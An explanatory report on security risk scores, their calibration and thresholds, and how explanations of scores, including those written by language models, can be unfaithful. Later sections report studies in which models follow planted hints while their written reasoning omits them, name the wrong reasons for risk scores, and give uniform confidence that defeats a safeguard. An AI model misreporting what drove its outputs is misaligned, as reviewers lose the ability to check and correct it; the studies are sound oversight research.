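User-behaviour scores are often sums. Each alert adds its rule's points to the account's total, and the software flags the account when the total passes a threshold. Three alerts at 47 points each, the value Elastic gives its office rule, add up to 141, which cannot be a probability.

Sums work badly because some rules fire constantly. An administrator who sets off a noisy rule ten times before lunch outscores an intruder who sets off two rules that hardly ever fire. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the logs of a very large company and combined the same alerts in different ways. With an allowance of ten false alerts a day, adding scores found 2% of the attacks. A formula that treats each alert as a separate chance of an attack found 10%, and a version that heavily discounts frequent rules found 49%. In that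 version, a rule with score $s$ that fires $f$ times a day gets the weight $w$, and each new alert raises the account's risk $r$:

$$w = \frac{s}{1 + f/10}, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = 1-(1-r)(1-w).$$

Suppose every rule in the example has a score of 0.8, but the noisy one fires 90 times a day across the company and the rare ones fire once. Adding the scores gives the administrator 8.0 and the intruder 1.6. The formula gives the administrator 0.57 and the intruder 0.93, so the intruder ranks higher.

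How long past alerts count towards a risk score also matters. In Canale's simulation, risk faded over time, and lengthening its half-life from one hour to 24 raised false alerts from 9.7 to 120 a day. The simulation had complete logs, which favour methods that combine signals. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's methods found the staged attacks within the ten-alert allowance only once.

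The improved score always lies between 0 and 1, but it still isn't a probability. The formula treats alerts as independent evidence, but a single malicious document can set off both the Sigma and the Elastic version of the office rule. The account's risk then rises twice for one event.

### Counting the same fact twice

Reviewers can count the same evidence twice when they adjust a score by hand. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the inputs to EPSS include the flaw's age, its CVSS judgements, online mentions and publicly available exploit code. A reviewer who raises a flaw's score because they found exploit code for it is probably counting that code a second time.

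A reviewer who adjusts a score for evidence the model has already used can make a large error. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flaw has a 1% chance of exploitation without published exploit code, or odds of 1 to 99, and that published code multiplies the odds by ten. The model already accounts for the code, so its odds are 10 to 99, or about 9%. If the reviewer sees the code and multiplies by ten again, the odds become 100 to 99, or about 50%.

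Multiplying EPSS by CVSS to combine likelihood with damage has a milder form of the same fault. It counts ease of exploitation twice, because the CVSS Base score includes it and it also feeds into EPSS. Using only the part of CVSS that describes damage would avoid most of the overlap.

The reviewer needs the list of inputs and the time of the last update to know whether a fact is new to the score. Exploit code that appeared this morning may not be reflected in a score from last night. Methods such as Shapley values, which divide a score among its inputs, can help show what the model used, but a score can also reflect a fact that isn't on the list, through a related input. For example, a model without access to exploit code might still use the burst of online discussion that followed the code's release.

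### Calibration

A risk score is calibrated if its probabilities match how often cases turn out bad. For example, about 20% of the cases scored at 20% should turn out bad. A score can rank cases well without being calibrated. Halving every probability in a well-calibrated system would keep the cases in the same order but make the probabilities too low.

Announcements of better models often report only ranking. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives the version in use since June 2026 a ranking score of 0.633, up from 0.514. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.0. The company also reports better calibration, which matters to anyone who uses the scores as probabilities, but the ranking score is not evidence of better calibration.

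Calibration can also worsen while ranking stays excellent. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of files and ran it on files from the next eleven months. It still ranked malware above harmless files almost perfectly, but the threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. At 100,000 harmless files a day, the 0.62% rate produces 620 false alerts instead of the 100 the approver expected.

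Using a model on a new population can do far more damage. Suppose a model is calibrated on test data in which half the records are attacks, and a SOC then applies it to alerts where only one in 10,000 comes from an attack, roughly the rate Ndichu and colleagues report for one large site. If the evidence separates attacks from harmless activity equally well in both settings, a score of 99% now corresponds to a true probability of about 1%. The model would still rank cases in the same order, so a demonstration on the test data could look excellent.

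Checking calibration takes more past cases with known outcomes than people tend to expect. If 200 accounts each scored 5%, about ten should be compromised, but chance alone could easily produce anything from four to sixteen.

### Where to set the threshold

With a calibrated probability, the threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that an intruder is using an account. Locking the account is a mistake with probability $1-p$ and then costs $C_{FP}$. Leaving it open is a mistake with probability $p$ and then costs $C_{FN}$. Locking is cheaper on average when

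$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

Suppose a wrongful lockout costs 50 in lost work and a missed intruder costs 950. The threshold for locking an account is 50/(50 + 950), or 5%. At exactly 5%, nineteen of every twenty locked accounts have no intruder, and those nineteen wrongful lockouts cost 950, the same as missing the one intruder. If locking the right account also costs something, that amount comes off the 950.

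A threshold of one half is right only if it is equally harmful to ignore a flaw that is later exploited and to act on one that never is, though many people would choose that threshold by instinct. Koscinski and colleagues, cited by Hellsten and colleagues, found that only 19.9% of later-exploited flaws ever had an EPSS score above 0.5, so a team that waited for such a score would have missed about four fifths of them.

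Poor calibration can make the rule lock accounts it should leave open and leave open accounts it should lock. If the model puts 1,000 accounts at 6% when the true figure is 2%, the rule locks them all, 980 of them wrongly, at a cost of 49,000. Leaving them open would have cost 19,000. If the model puts 1,000 accounts at 4% when the true figure is 12%, the rule leaves them open at a cost of 114,000, although locking them would have cost 44,000. The formula is correct in both cases, but the probability it uses is wrong. If the model's ranking of accounts is sound, the remedy is to use past cases to find the raw score at which 5% of accounts turned out bad.

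The probability must also cover the same period as the costs. The flaw that CMS's security officer accepted has a 30-day probability of 1%, which is below a 5% threshold. If the next chance to fix it is a year away, the relevant probability is closer to 11.5%, well above the threshold.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply this formula to security alerts. Their January 2026 results come from simulation, and no analyst took part. They designed a study with 40 people but left it for future work. In the simulation, two conventional models scored records from a public set of network traffic, and fixed rules stood in for analysts under three displays:

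- With only the model's label on display, the simulated analyst passed on alerts at a raw probability of 50% or more.
- With the raw probability on display, the analyst waited for 70%, on the assumption that people over-trust such numbers.
- With a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation, the analyst acted at 9.09%, which is the formula's answer when a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alert.

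For one of the models, a random forest, missed attacks fell from 27,400 under the first display to 77 under the third, false alerts rose from 12,034 to 18,007, and total cost fell by 93%. The paper attributes gains of this kind to better trust signals, but the threshold also changed with the display, from 50% to 9%, so the simulation can't separate the two effects. Most of the gain may come from the lower threshold. The safety rule for uncertain alerts had no effect because it covered only probabilities between 45% and 55%, which were already far above that threshold. The supposedly harmful second display led to a slightly lower total cost than the first for the random forest, though it was much worse for the other model. The paper usefully shows how much the wrong threshold can raise total cost, but it provides no evidence about how analysts respond to a confidence display.

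The formula also does not account for how many cases a team can handle. If analysts have time for fifty alerts a day and the rule sends them five hundred, each false alert they read wastes time and also displaces a case that nobody then reads. The approver must either raise $C_{FP}$ to reflect this or rank the cases and take the top fifty. A threshold chosen on past data may also fail to keep the workload steady. When Canale fixed thresholds in advance to allow ten false alerts a day, the better methods exceeded ten in two to four of the seven test simulations.

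### Errors that fall on one group

An overall error rate can hide a group that gets most of the errors. Canale tested a malware classifier on harmless programs built with familiar development tools, and it flagged 0.09% of them. It flagged 29.9% of harmless programs built with a set of tools absent from its training data. If one team used those unfamiliar tools and built 1% of a company's harmless programs, the overall false-alert rate would be only about 0.4%, but that team would get about three quarters of the false alerts.

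Even a perfectly calibrated score can lead the software to wrongly lock out one group far more often than another. Suppose the score gives every account either a 2% or a 20% chance of having been taken over, and the software locks any account above 5%. The higher score goes to 50 of 1,000 employees and 500 of 1,000 contractors, because intruders take over contractors' accounts more often. Among people whose accounts have not been taken over, the software locks out 40 of 971 employees (4%) and 400 of 890 contractors (45%). Every probability is correct, but these contractors are about eleven times as likely as these employees to lose access. Whoever approves the model has to decide whether that is acceptable, or whether contractors should get a gentler response, such as a second login check.

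### Numbers written by a language model

A language model that writes "risk: 82" generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text. The number may not be based on any record of how often similar cases turned out badly, so a reviewer can read it as an 82% probability only if someone has checked that about 82% of cases with that score turn out badly.

Some models do well on such checks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each and asked for a confidence with every answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, close to the one human tester's 0.105, but five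 of the fifteen did worse than random guessing. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models and found that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but got about 82% of its answers right, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

Badly calibrated confidence scores can still help a reviewer sort a queue. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model for its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in mathematics. Its probabilities were much too high, but when a conjecture it resolved was compared with one it didn't, the resolved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. A reviewer can use such scores to choose which cases to look at first, but not to judge whether a case's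 probability is above 5%.

Training can also make a model's confidence scores meaningless. Canale fine-tuned small models to triage alerts on examples that all had a confidence of 0.9, and the models then gave 0.9 for every answer. A safeguard that let them close an alert only at 0.9 or above therefore never prevented them from closing one. One of these models left no alert open for 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict.

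Dixit and colleagues asked a small model for the eight CVSS judgements that determine a flaw's severity score, and for the score itself. The score matched the judgements in only 3.4% of cases. When ordinary software calculated the score from the same judgements, the share of flaws with the right severity label rose from 20.8% to 43.5%. Fine-tuning raised that share to about 70% and removed nearly all the mismatch between scores and judgements. A reviewer should therefore ask the model for the judgements and use ordinary software to calculate the score.

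*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight mostly older models on 240 bug bounty reports. With prompting alone, no model got the severity level right more than half the time, and every set-up scored at least 45% of the reports too high. The models tended to treat possible damage as proven and to assume the worst where details were missing. In a small follow-up, a current model made a similar mistake, inferring an account takeover that the reporter hadn't claimed. This upward bias isn't unique to AI. NVD's stated practice is also to assume the worst where details are missing, and to score a flaw published with no details at 10.0.

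Asking twice may produce two different numbers. The available measurements come mostly from outside security, and they vary:

- In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), the most stable of three models gave the same mark on repetition about 72% of the time.
- In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), repeated ratings of customer comments agreed exactly 87% of the time and within one point 99.9% of the time.
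- In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which scored the safety of AI systems from 0 to 100, a single run for the safer systems was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run result.

A swing of eight points would often carry an account across a threshold of 80. Averaging several runs reduces the swing but doesn't correct errors that recur in every run. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a plain language model judged the urgency of 50 medical cases ten times and got the same 12 wrong each time. Changing the model can shift all the scores at once. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an upgrade shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. An organisation that sets a threshold for one version should test it again before switching to the next. Human scorers are also inconsistent. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional CVSS users in which the same person's ratings changed over time.

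### Approving the model and approving one score

A reviewer who approves a scoring model has to answer every question in the table for the whole population, and answer them again when the model version, the population or the costs change.

The reviewer of a single score can take most of those answers as settled. They still need to know what the number means and which facts went into it, so they can tell whether the score already reflects what they know about the case. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS* quotes FIRST's own advice that evidence of actual exploitation should supersede the EPSS score. Local knowledge can also justify a lower score, for instance if the flawed program runs only on a machine with no network connection.

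Suppose a model gives an account a risk score of 8%, above the 5% threshold for locking it, mainly because of a login from Lisbon. The reviewer phones the employee, using the number in her personnel file in case an intruder has changed the one on the account, and learns that she is at a conference there. The call adds new evidence because the model had the login's location but not the reason for it. If the software allows it, the reviewer can then rescore the account with her usual location to see whether anything else looks wrong. But if the model already used the login time, a reviewer who raises another account from 4% to 6% because of a 3 a.m. login locks it on no new evidence.

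Reviewers often have no relevant information that the model lacked, and then following the threshold is usually sensible. Field studies can show whether overriding a score leads to better decisions than following it. But if reviewers almost always follow the score, it is in effect the decision, which is how the EU's highest court treated a German credit agency's scores in the SCHUFA case. If reviewers keep unlocking the accounts of people at conferences, the model probably needs access to the travel calendar.

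## How explanations are produced and how they can be wrong

The reviewer who phoned the employee in Lisbon accepted without checking that the login there was the main reason for her account's score. The reviewer learned the reason for the login from the call, but the call couldn't show whether the login had raised the score.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what made the system produce its output. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes this from plausibility, since an explanation may sound right without being faithful. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the output, from unsound ones, which include factors that didn't. If the explanation of the Lisbon score was unsound, the phone call was about something that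 hadn't affected the score. If it was incomplete, the reviewer may have unlocked the account without learning what else had raised the score.

An invented score is small enough to test every kind of explanation by hand:

$$\text{score} = 10 + 30A + 20B + 40AB$$

Suppose an account's risk score is $10 + 30A + 20B + 40AB$, where $A$ is 1 if the account logged in from a new country, $B$ is 1 if it downloaded unusually many files, and each is otherwise 0. The score is 10 with neither event, 40 with only the new country, 30 with only the downloads, and 100 with both. The software locks the account at 50 or above, so neither event alone triggers a lock. The last term is an interaction, which adds 40 points only when both events happen. This is fairly sensible because employees travel, and they download files at their desks, but a stranger with a stolen password tends to log in from a new country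 and download many files at the same time.

### Models simple enough to read

Anyone with this formula can calculate any score and see why it came out as it did. To build such a model from data, a developer gives a training program past cases with known outcomes and limits the model to a short form, such as a formula with a few terms, a small decision tree or a list of if-then rules. The reviewer can then read the model itself, as they can read the CVSS formula or a detection rule.

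A reviewer can understand how a model makes decisions and still miss what is wrong with it. For *SoK*, a survey of explanation methods in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) trained a nine-node decision tree to separate malicious network connections from harmless ones. The tree relied on each connection's start time and source port. The start time was a running count of seconds, so every future connection would have a value that was not in the training data. The operating system usually picks the source port arbitrarily. Both inputs predicted well only because of how the dataset's creators had recorded their attacks. A reviewer who knows networks would notice the problem quickly, but someone who knows only how to read a decision tree would probably approve the tree.

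Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that transparency is necessary for understanding but doesn't guarantee it. Understanding also depends on clear labels. Nadeem and colleagues mention security studies that replaced input names with integers, which makes even a short model unreadable.

### Dividing the score among its inputs

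Many scoring models are too large to read, so developers use separate software to work out afterwards what produced a given score. The most common method is feature attribution with Shapley values, usually through SHAP. SHAP takes the model, the case and a baseline, a set of values that stand for each input being "absent".

The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. In the example, the baseline is an account with neither event, which scores 10:

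- If the new country comes first, it adds 30 points, and the downloads then add 60.
- If the downloads come first, they add 20 points, and the new country then adds 70.

The new country's average is 50 and the downloads' average is 40. Together with the baseline of 10, they add up to the score of 100. For $n$ inputs, with $v(S)$ as the score when only the inputs in the set $S$ have their real values, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

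$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so in practice software samples them or uses a shortcut that works for one type of model.

The reviewer sees two bars, 50 for the new country and 40 for the downloads. The bars don't show that the score depends on the combination of the two. The second model in this table has identical bars, even though it has no interaction between the two factors.

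| Model | Neither | New country only | Downloads only | Both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 + 30A + 20B + 40AB$ | 10 | 40 | 30 | 100 | 50 and 40 |
| $10 + 50A + 40B$ | 10 | 60 | 50 | 100 | 50 and 40 |
| $10 + 80A + 10AB$ | 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 85 and 5 |

The difference can affect whether a reviewer unlocks the account. If the employee turns out to be on a business trip, the reviewer may want to discount the new country. That leaves a score of 30 under the first model, which unlocks the account, but 50 under the second, which keeps it locked.

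The bars also depend on the baseline. Suppose the software compares the account with the sales team, whose members are always logging in from new countries. The baseline is then an account with $A = 1$, which scores 40. The new country now gets 0 points and the downloads get 60, although the account, the model and the score are the same. Both sets of bars are correct, but they show different comparisons, and a reviewer who doesn't know the baseline can't tell which comparison the software has made.

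Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem. If the two events always happen together in the company's records, perhaps because people copy their files before working abroad, the first and third models in the table give the same score to every account in those records. They differ only on accounts with just one of the events, which the records don't contain. The Shapley calculation includes such accounts, so the first model gets bars of 50 and 40 while the third gets 85 and 5. Some versions of the method avoid these unseen combinations by filling in each missing input with a value that usually accompanies the known ones. When inputs always occur together, this splits the credit equally, even if the model uses only one of them.

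A third difficulty is that different methods give different answers. LIME, the other common method, makes many altered copies of the case, scores each with the model, and fits a simple additive formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. An additive formula can't match all four scores in the example. If LIME gives no weight to the account with neither event, which resembles the original least, it fits the other three perfectly with $-30 + 70A + 60B$. Neither method has made a mistake, but LIME's bars are 70 and 60 instead of 50 and 40.

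On real security data, disagreement between explanation methods can change what an analyst looks at. Nadeem and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to 140 network connections scored by a larger model and found a 25.5% disagreement rate among the top three inputs. For one false alert, SHAP gave the most weight to the state of the connection, while LIME gave that input almost none.

In *SoK*, another survey, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) tried seven attribution methods on one suspicious sequence of log events from a storage system. Three methods ranked the first event, the routine receipt of a block of data, as the most important, while others counted it as evidence against an attack. A security expert with more than ten years' experience thought it should not have ranked near the top.

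The expert's surprise is weaker evidence than it seems, because it reflects what should matter, not what the model actually used. Another expert, shown ten-item lists of the features behind a malware verdict, would have used only the methods that ranked an expected feature first. That rule favors the most plausible method, but if the model had relied on an irrelevant feature, a faithful method would have listed it and the expert would have discarded the list.

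Someone who wants to mislead a reviewer can also manipulate an explanation, as Nadeem and colleagues and Bhusal and colleagues both warn.

### Finding a change that would alter the outcome

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for the smallest change to a case's inputs that would move the score across the threshold and change the outcome. It uses the model, a list of inputs it may alter and a measure of each change's size. In the example, it might report that the account would have stayed open if the login had come from a familiar country. That is correct because the score without the new country is 30, which is below the threshold.

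This counterfactual shows that one change is enough, which the bars did not, but it doesn't show how much either input matters. A model that gives an account with one event a score of 49 and a model that gives it 10 would produce the same explanation, although the first score is within a point of locking the account. Removing the downloads instead gives a second counterfactual, with a score of 40. Software that displays only one change may lead the reviewer to check the travel calendar when the downloads deserve as much attention.

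The main failure is an explanation that proposes an impossible or meaningless change. Nadeem and colleagues took a harmless connection that their larger model rated 65% likely to be malicious. When they moved its start time back four weeks, the model rated it 94% likely to be harmless. This result is useless as advice to an analyst, but it is very informative for the person approving the model because it shows that the score depends on the date. A search restricted to realistic changes would have missed this, so someone approving a model may need different search settings from someone reviewing a single alert.

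Good counterfactuals can be easy to use. Bhusal and colleagues also ran DeepAID, which looks for the nearest normal sequence, on the log sequence where the attribution methods disagreed. It changed only the event that came next, from an error to "Verification succeeded". This gives an analyst a single event to check, whereas the attribution methods produced seven differently coloured columns. The analyst still has to find out whether the error came from an attack.

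### Reasons in ordinary language

Language models now write many of the explanations that reviewers read. Some of these explanations start from an attribution. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) scored people in four datasets on credit, employment and education, then had five language models explain the unfavourable decisions. Each prompt described the data, explained Shapley values, and listed the person's details beside typical values for accepted people, the predicted probability and threshold, and the three inputs with the largest Shapley values. One letter told a loan applicant that the requested term of 48 months had counted most against them, and that approved applicants averaged around 18 months.

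Such text is far easier to read than a list of decimals, but the language model that writes it can introduce its own errors. The language models made plausible but false statements, more often about some social groups than others, because certain input values triggered these errors. They also gave some groups less explanation or more negative explanation when the prompt revealed a characteristic such as sex or race. The scoring model had never received those characteristics, so the difference came entirely from the writing. A reviewer comparing two of these explanations could easily think the scoring model had treated the two people differently.

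In other products, the same language model produces both the score and the reasons, with no guarantee that the reasons affected the score. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY, 2026) tested this on a task similar to alert triage. The researchers wrote 100 requests to a chatbot, each an ordinary request with three or four risky passages added, such as personal data or an attempt to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. Eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models each scored every request for risk from 1 to 5 and named three types of risk as the main influences on the score.

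The researchers then tested those claims by changing the requests. They tested whether a passage was necessary by deleting it and checking whether the score changed. They tested whether it was sufficient by keeping it, deleting the other risky passages, and checking whether the score stayed the same. They ran each version three times. In 25.8% of cases, a risk the model had not named proved more necessary than the weakest one it had named. The figure for sufficiency was 8.9%. These rates probably understate the problem, because a list of three could rarely leave out more than one of the risks present. In a second task, where models matched clients with financial advisers using 18 facts about each client, the figures were 57.6% for necessity and 58.1% for sufficiency.

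When both events in the invented score have happened, each is necessary for the lock, because removing either one leaves the account unlocked. Neither is sufficient, because alone they score only 40 and 30. A rationale that calls the new country "the reason for the lock" would therefore pass the necessity test but fail the sufficiency test.

Pawar and colleagues also found that attempts to bypass safeguards appeared in the models' stated reasons more often than any other risk, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the scores. A manager who ranked the risks' influence by counting stated reasons would therefore get the order wrong. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning setting from none to high helped in one respect, reducing the share of risk scores with an omission under the sufficiency test from 25% to 3%.

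Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like a record of how they reached the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether it is by giving 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models whose parameters are public. The models answered each question once without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another falsely told the model that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and another language model then judged whether their written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

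It did so in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Among the text hints, the rate was lowest for the supposed earlier answer, at 35.5%. This is relevant to a SOC because an alert's history often includes an earlier verdict. A model could follow that verdict and then write a rationale about login times, though the study did not include security alerts.

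Reviewers often see less than the full reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion study, used a keyword search to check the reasoning and the final answer separately in 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in another 11.8%. Someone reading only the final answers would have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time.

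These percentages depend on the test method as well as the model. A second way of judging the same cases in *Lie to Me* put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, while an earlier study by other researchers had found 39%. The difference is probably due in part to Young's more explicit hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. On that view, some omissions come from summarising rather than misreporting. This is a fair objection to using the rate as a measure of faithfulness, but a reviewer still needs to know if an old verdict in the ticket changed the score, whatever the reason it was omitted.

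Newer models are likely to do better. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length are significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that influenced them. But Young's results vary enough that an organisation should test the model it uses with the kinds of irrelevant information its tickets contain.

### The dispute over readable models

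Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should avoid most of these problems by using readable models wherever the stakes are high. Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations is that if one matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that doesn't match perfectly must be wrong somewhere, and the reader usually can't tell where.

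Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simpler model to approximate it, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin, who doesn't claim that COMPAS is fair, replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the approximation could use race even if COMPAS doesn't. She objects to the company keeping the model secret, because that leaves outsiders to argue over approximations.

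She also challenges the belief that readable models must be less accurate. A model with three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, more than half of all COMPAS forms contain an error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges must take that into account themselves, but many may not know this, and a judge who assumes the score already includes it won't count it at all. With a three-rule model, the judge could easily see what was missing.

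Defenders of after-the-fact explanation have three replies. Bhusal and colleagues point out that complex models often do much better on raw data such as system logs, where nobody has prepared a short list of meaningful inputs. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that courts may need an explanation of a model that is already in use. It also repeats a warning that somebody must verify any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable", and the tree that relied on start times shows why this is necessary.

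Rudin's argument about imperfect copies also applies to some methods better than others. It fits LIME, which builds an approximate copy of the model around one case. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further, describing after-the-fact explanations in general as having no formal connection to the original model. That is too strong for Shapley values, which come from running the model and, when calculated in full, add up exactly to the difference between the score and the baseline. They are correct for that narrow purpose, but they mislead when someone reads them as a description of how the model works. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions", which would be a more accurate label in most security products.

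In the experiment by Nadeem and colleagues, the nine-node tree at first had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and on harmless connections) of 83.6%, against 86.4% for the larger model, so the more readable model seemed almost as accurate. When the researchers removed the start time and source port, the larger model fell to 74.4% and the tree to 58.1%, not far above the 50% of random guessing. Much of the tree's apparent accuracy had come from those two inputs, which would be worthless on a real network.

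This was one dataset and one very small tree. Rudin would advise building better inputs and trying again, as her own team did when predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where reworking the data improved results more than changing the algorithm. Nadeem and colleagues prefer to use the approaches together, with the larger model as a benchmark and its explanations as clues to better inputs for the readable model.

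For account scores built from a few dozen named inputs, Rudin has the better case. The reviewer can reasonably ask for a readable model trained on the same data, and for the difference in accuracy on recent cases. If the gap is a percentage point or two, the extra accuracy is unlikely to justify losing the ability to check individual scores. For malware files or raw logs, the gap may be large. If it is, after-the-fact explanations are the best available, and the reviewer needs a way to test them.

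### Checking a rationale against what runs

A written rationale for a detection rule is easier to check than one for a score because the reviewer can compare it with the text of the rule, which is what runs once converted for the SIEM. If a rationale for the office rule claims that it detects any program started by a malicious document, the reviewer can read the conditions and see that it covers only two office programs and two shells. A reviewer could have checked the Snort rule whose message named the wrong attack in the same way. Reading a rule shows what it matches but can't confirm claims about the world, such as that accountants never use PowerShell.

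The reviewer should look for missing reasons as well as false ones. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals by seven rule systems that controlled access to computer systems or decided eligibility for US benefits. Because the rules could be run on every possible case, software could compute exactly which facts caused each refusal. One family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough to bar them. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but it mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced its assets and reapplied, it would have been refused again because of the home.

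Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% mentioned no fact, or combination of facts, that the applicant could have changed to reverse the decision. Checking whether the stated reasons were true barely helped to identify these explanations. When GPT-6 Luna rated correctness, its ratings scored 0.62 at separating them from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When it instead rated whether acting on the explanation would work, its ratings scored 0.97.

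The same thing can happen with detection rules, since many have several alternative conditions. The published office rule, for instance, can match on either the started program's name or its folder. Suppose an office program keeps starting a harmless copy of a listed program from a listed folder. A rationale that mentions only the folder is true, but if the reviewer removes that folder from the rule, the alerts will continue because the program's name still matches. It is therefore more useful to ask whether changing a condition would stop the rule from matching, which a replay test can answer.

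A model that drafts explanations needs the rule itself. In the same study, when Arunkumar V withheld the rules from the strongest open model tested that way, the share of its explanations that could have led to a different decision fell from 97% to 58%. Adding one sentence that asked for every reason improved all 14 open models that had much room for improvement. The most capable commercial models did well without that sentence, at 92% to 99%, but averaged only 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons.

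A reviewer usually can't check the rationale for a score this way, because there is no readable text to compare it with. If the vendor discloses a formula like the invented one, the rationale is as easy to check as a rule's. Otherwise, the reviewer has to treat the rationale as a set of claims to test by changing the inputs, as Pawar and colleagues suggest. For the locked account, that means rescoring it with a familiar country, then with normal downloads, then with both. The scores would be 30, 40 and 10, which is enough to show that the lock depended on the combination of country and downloads.

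If a language model produces the score, the reviewer also needs to run the original case several times to see whether altering it changed the score by more than the model's ordinary variation. Few analysts will have time to do this for every alert, but someone can do it for a sample before the organisation approves the model. If the product can't rescore an altered case, the reviewer can't test the rationale and should decide from the logs.

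## What explanations do to reviewers' decisions

An explanation can be faithful and still lead the reviewer to a worse decision. The bars for the locked account were calculated correctly, but a reviewer who finds them convincing may not bother to phone the employee. Whether explanations help depends on how reviewers respond to them, so researchers have tried to answer the question with experiments.

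The experiments measure four different things that are easy to confuse. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 AI-drafted rules, 90 sound and 10 faulty. Without explanations, the reviewer approves 72 of the sound rules and 4 of the faulty ones. With explanations, the reviewer approves 86 sound rules and 8 faulty ones, and reports trusting the tool more.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
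|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Lower | Higher |
| Agreement with the AI | 76% | 94% |
| Accuracy overall | 78% | 88% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | 60% | 20% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the first three rows. But the organisation mainly wants a reviewer to catch faulty rules, and this reviewer now catches two instead of six.

### What analysts say they want

Security analysts say that explanations make them more willing to act on an AI's output. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people who work in SOCs and interviewed 24. While sorting alerts, the analysts wanted a brief reason for each flag, such as a link to a known malicious domain, and advice on what to do next. They had little interest in how the model worked. They were also willing to accept output from a less accurate model if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence.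 One analyst thought that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases. That estimate ignores what happens in the other 40%, when a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

The survey and interviews measured how much trust analysts said they had, but nobody scored their decisions. Rastogi and colleagues describe a separate comparison in which analysts sorted ten alerts with either basic explanations or ones adapted to their role. The adapted explanations cut the average time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time instead of 64%. They don't say how many analysts took part. A model can be confident and wrong, so trust that matches its confidence may still be misplaced.

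Explanations in almost any format seem to increase trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people used software based on Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. They trusted it more when it came with explanations, whether as visuals, rules or ordinary sentences, and the formats did not differ significantly.

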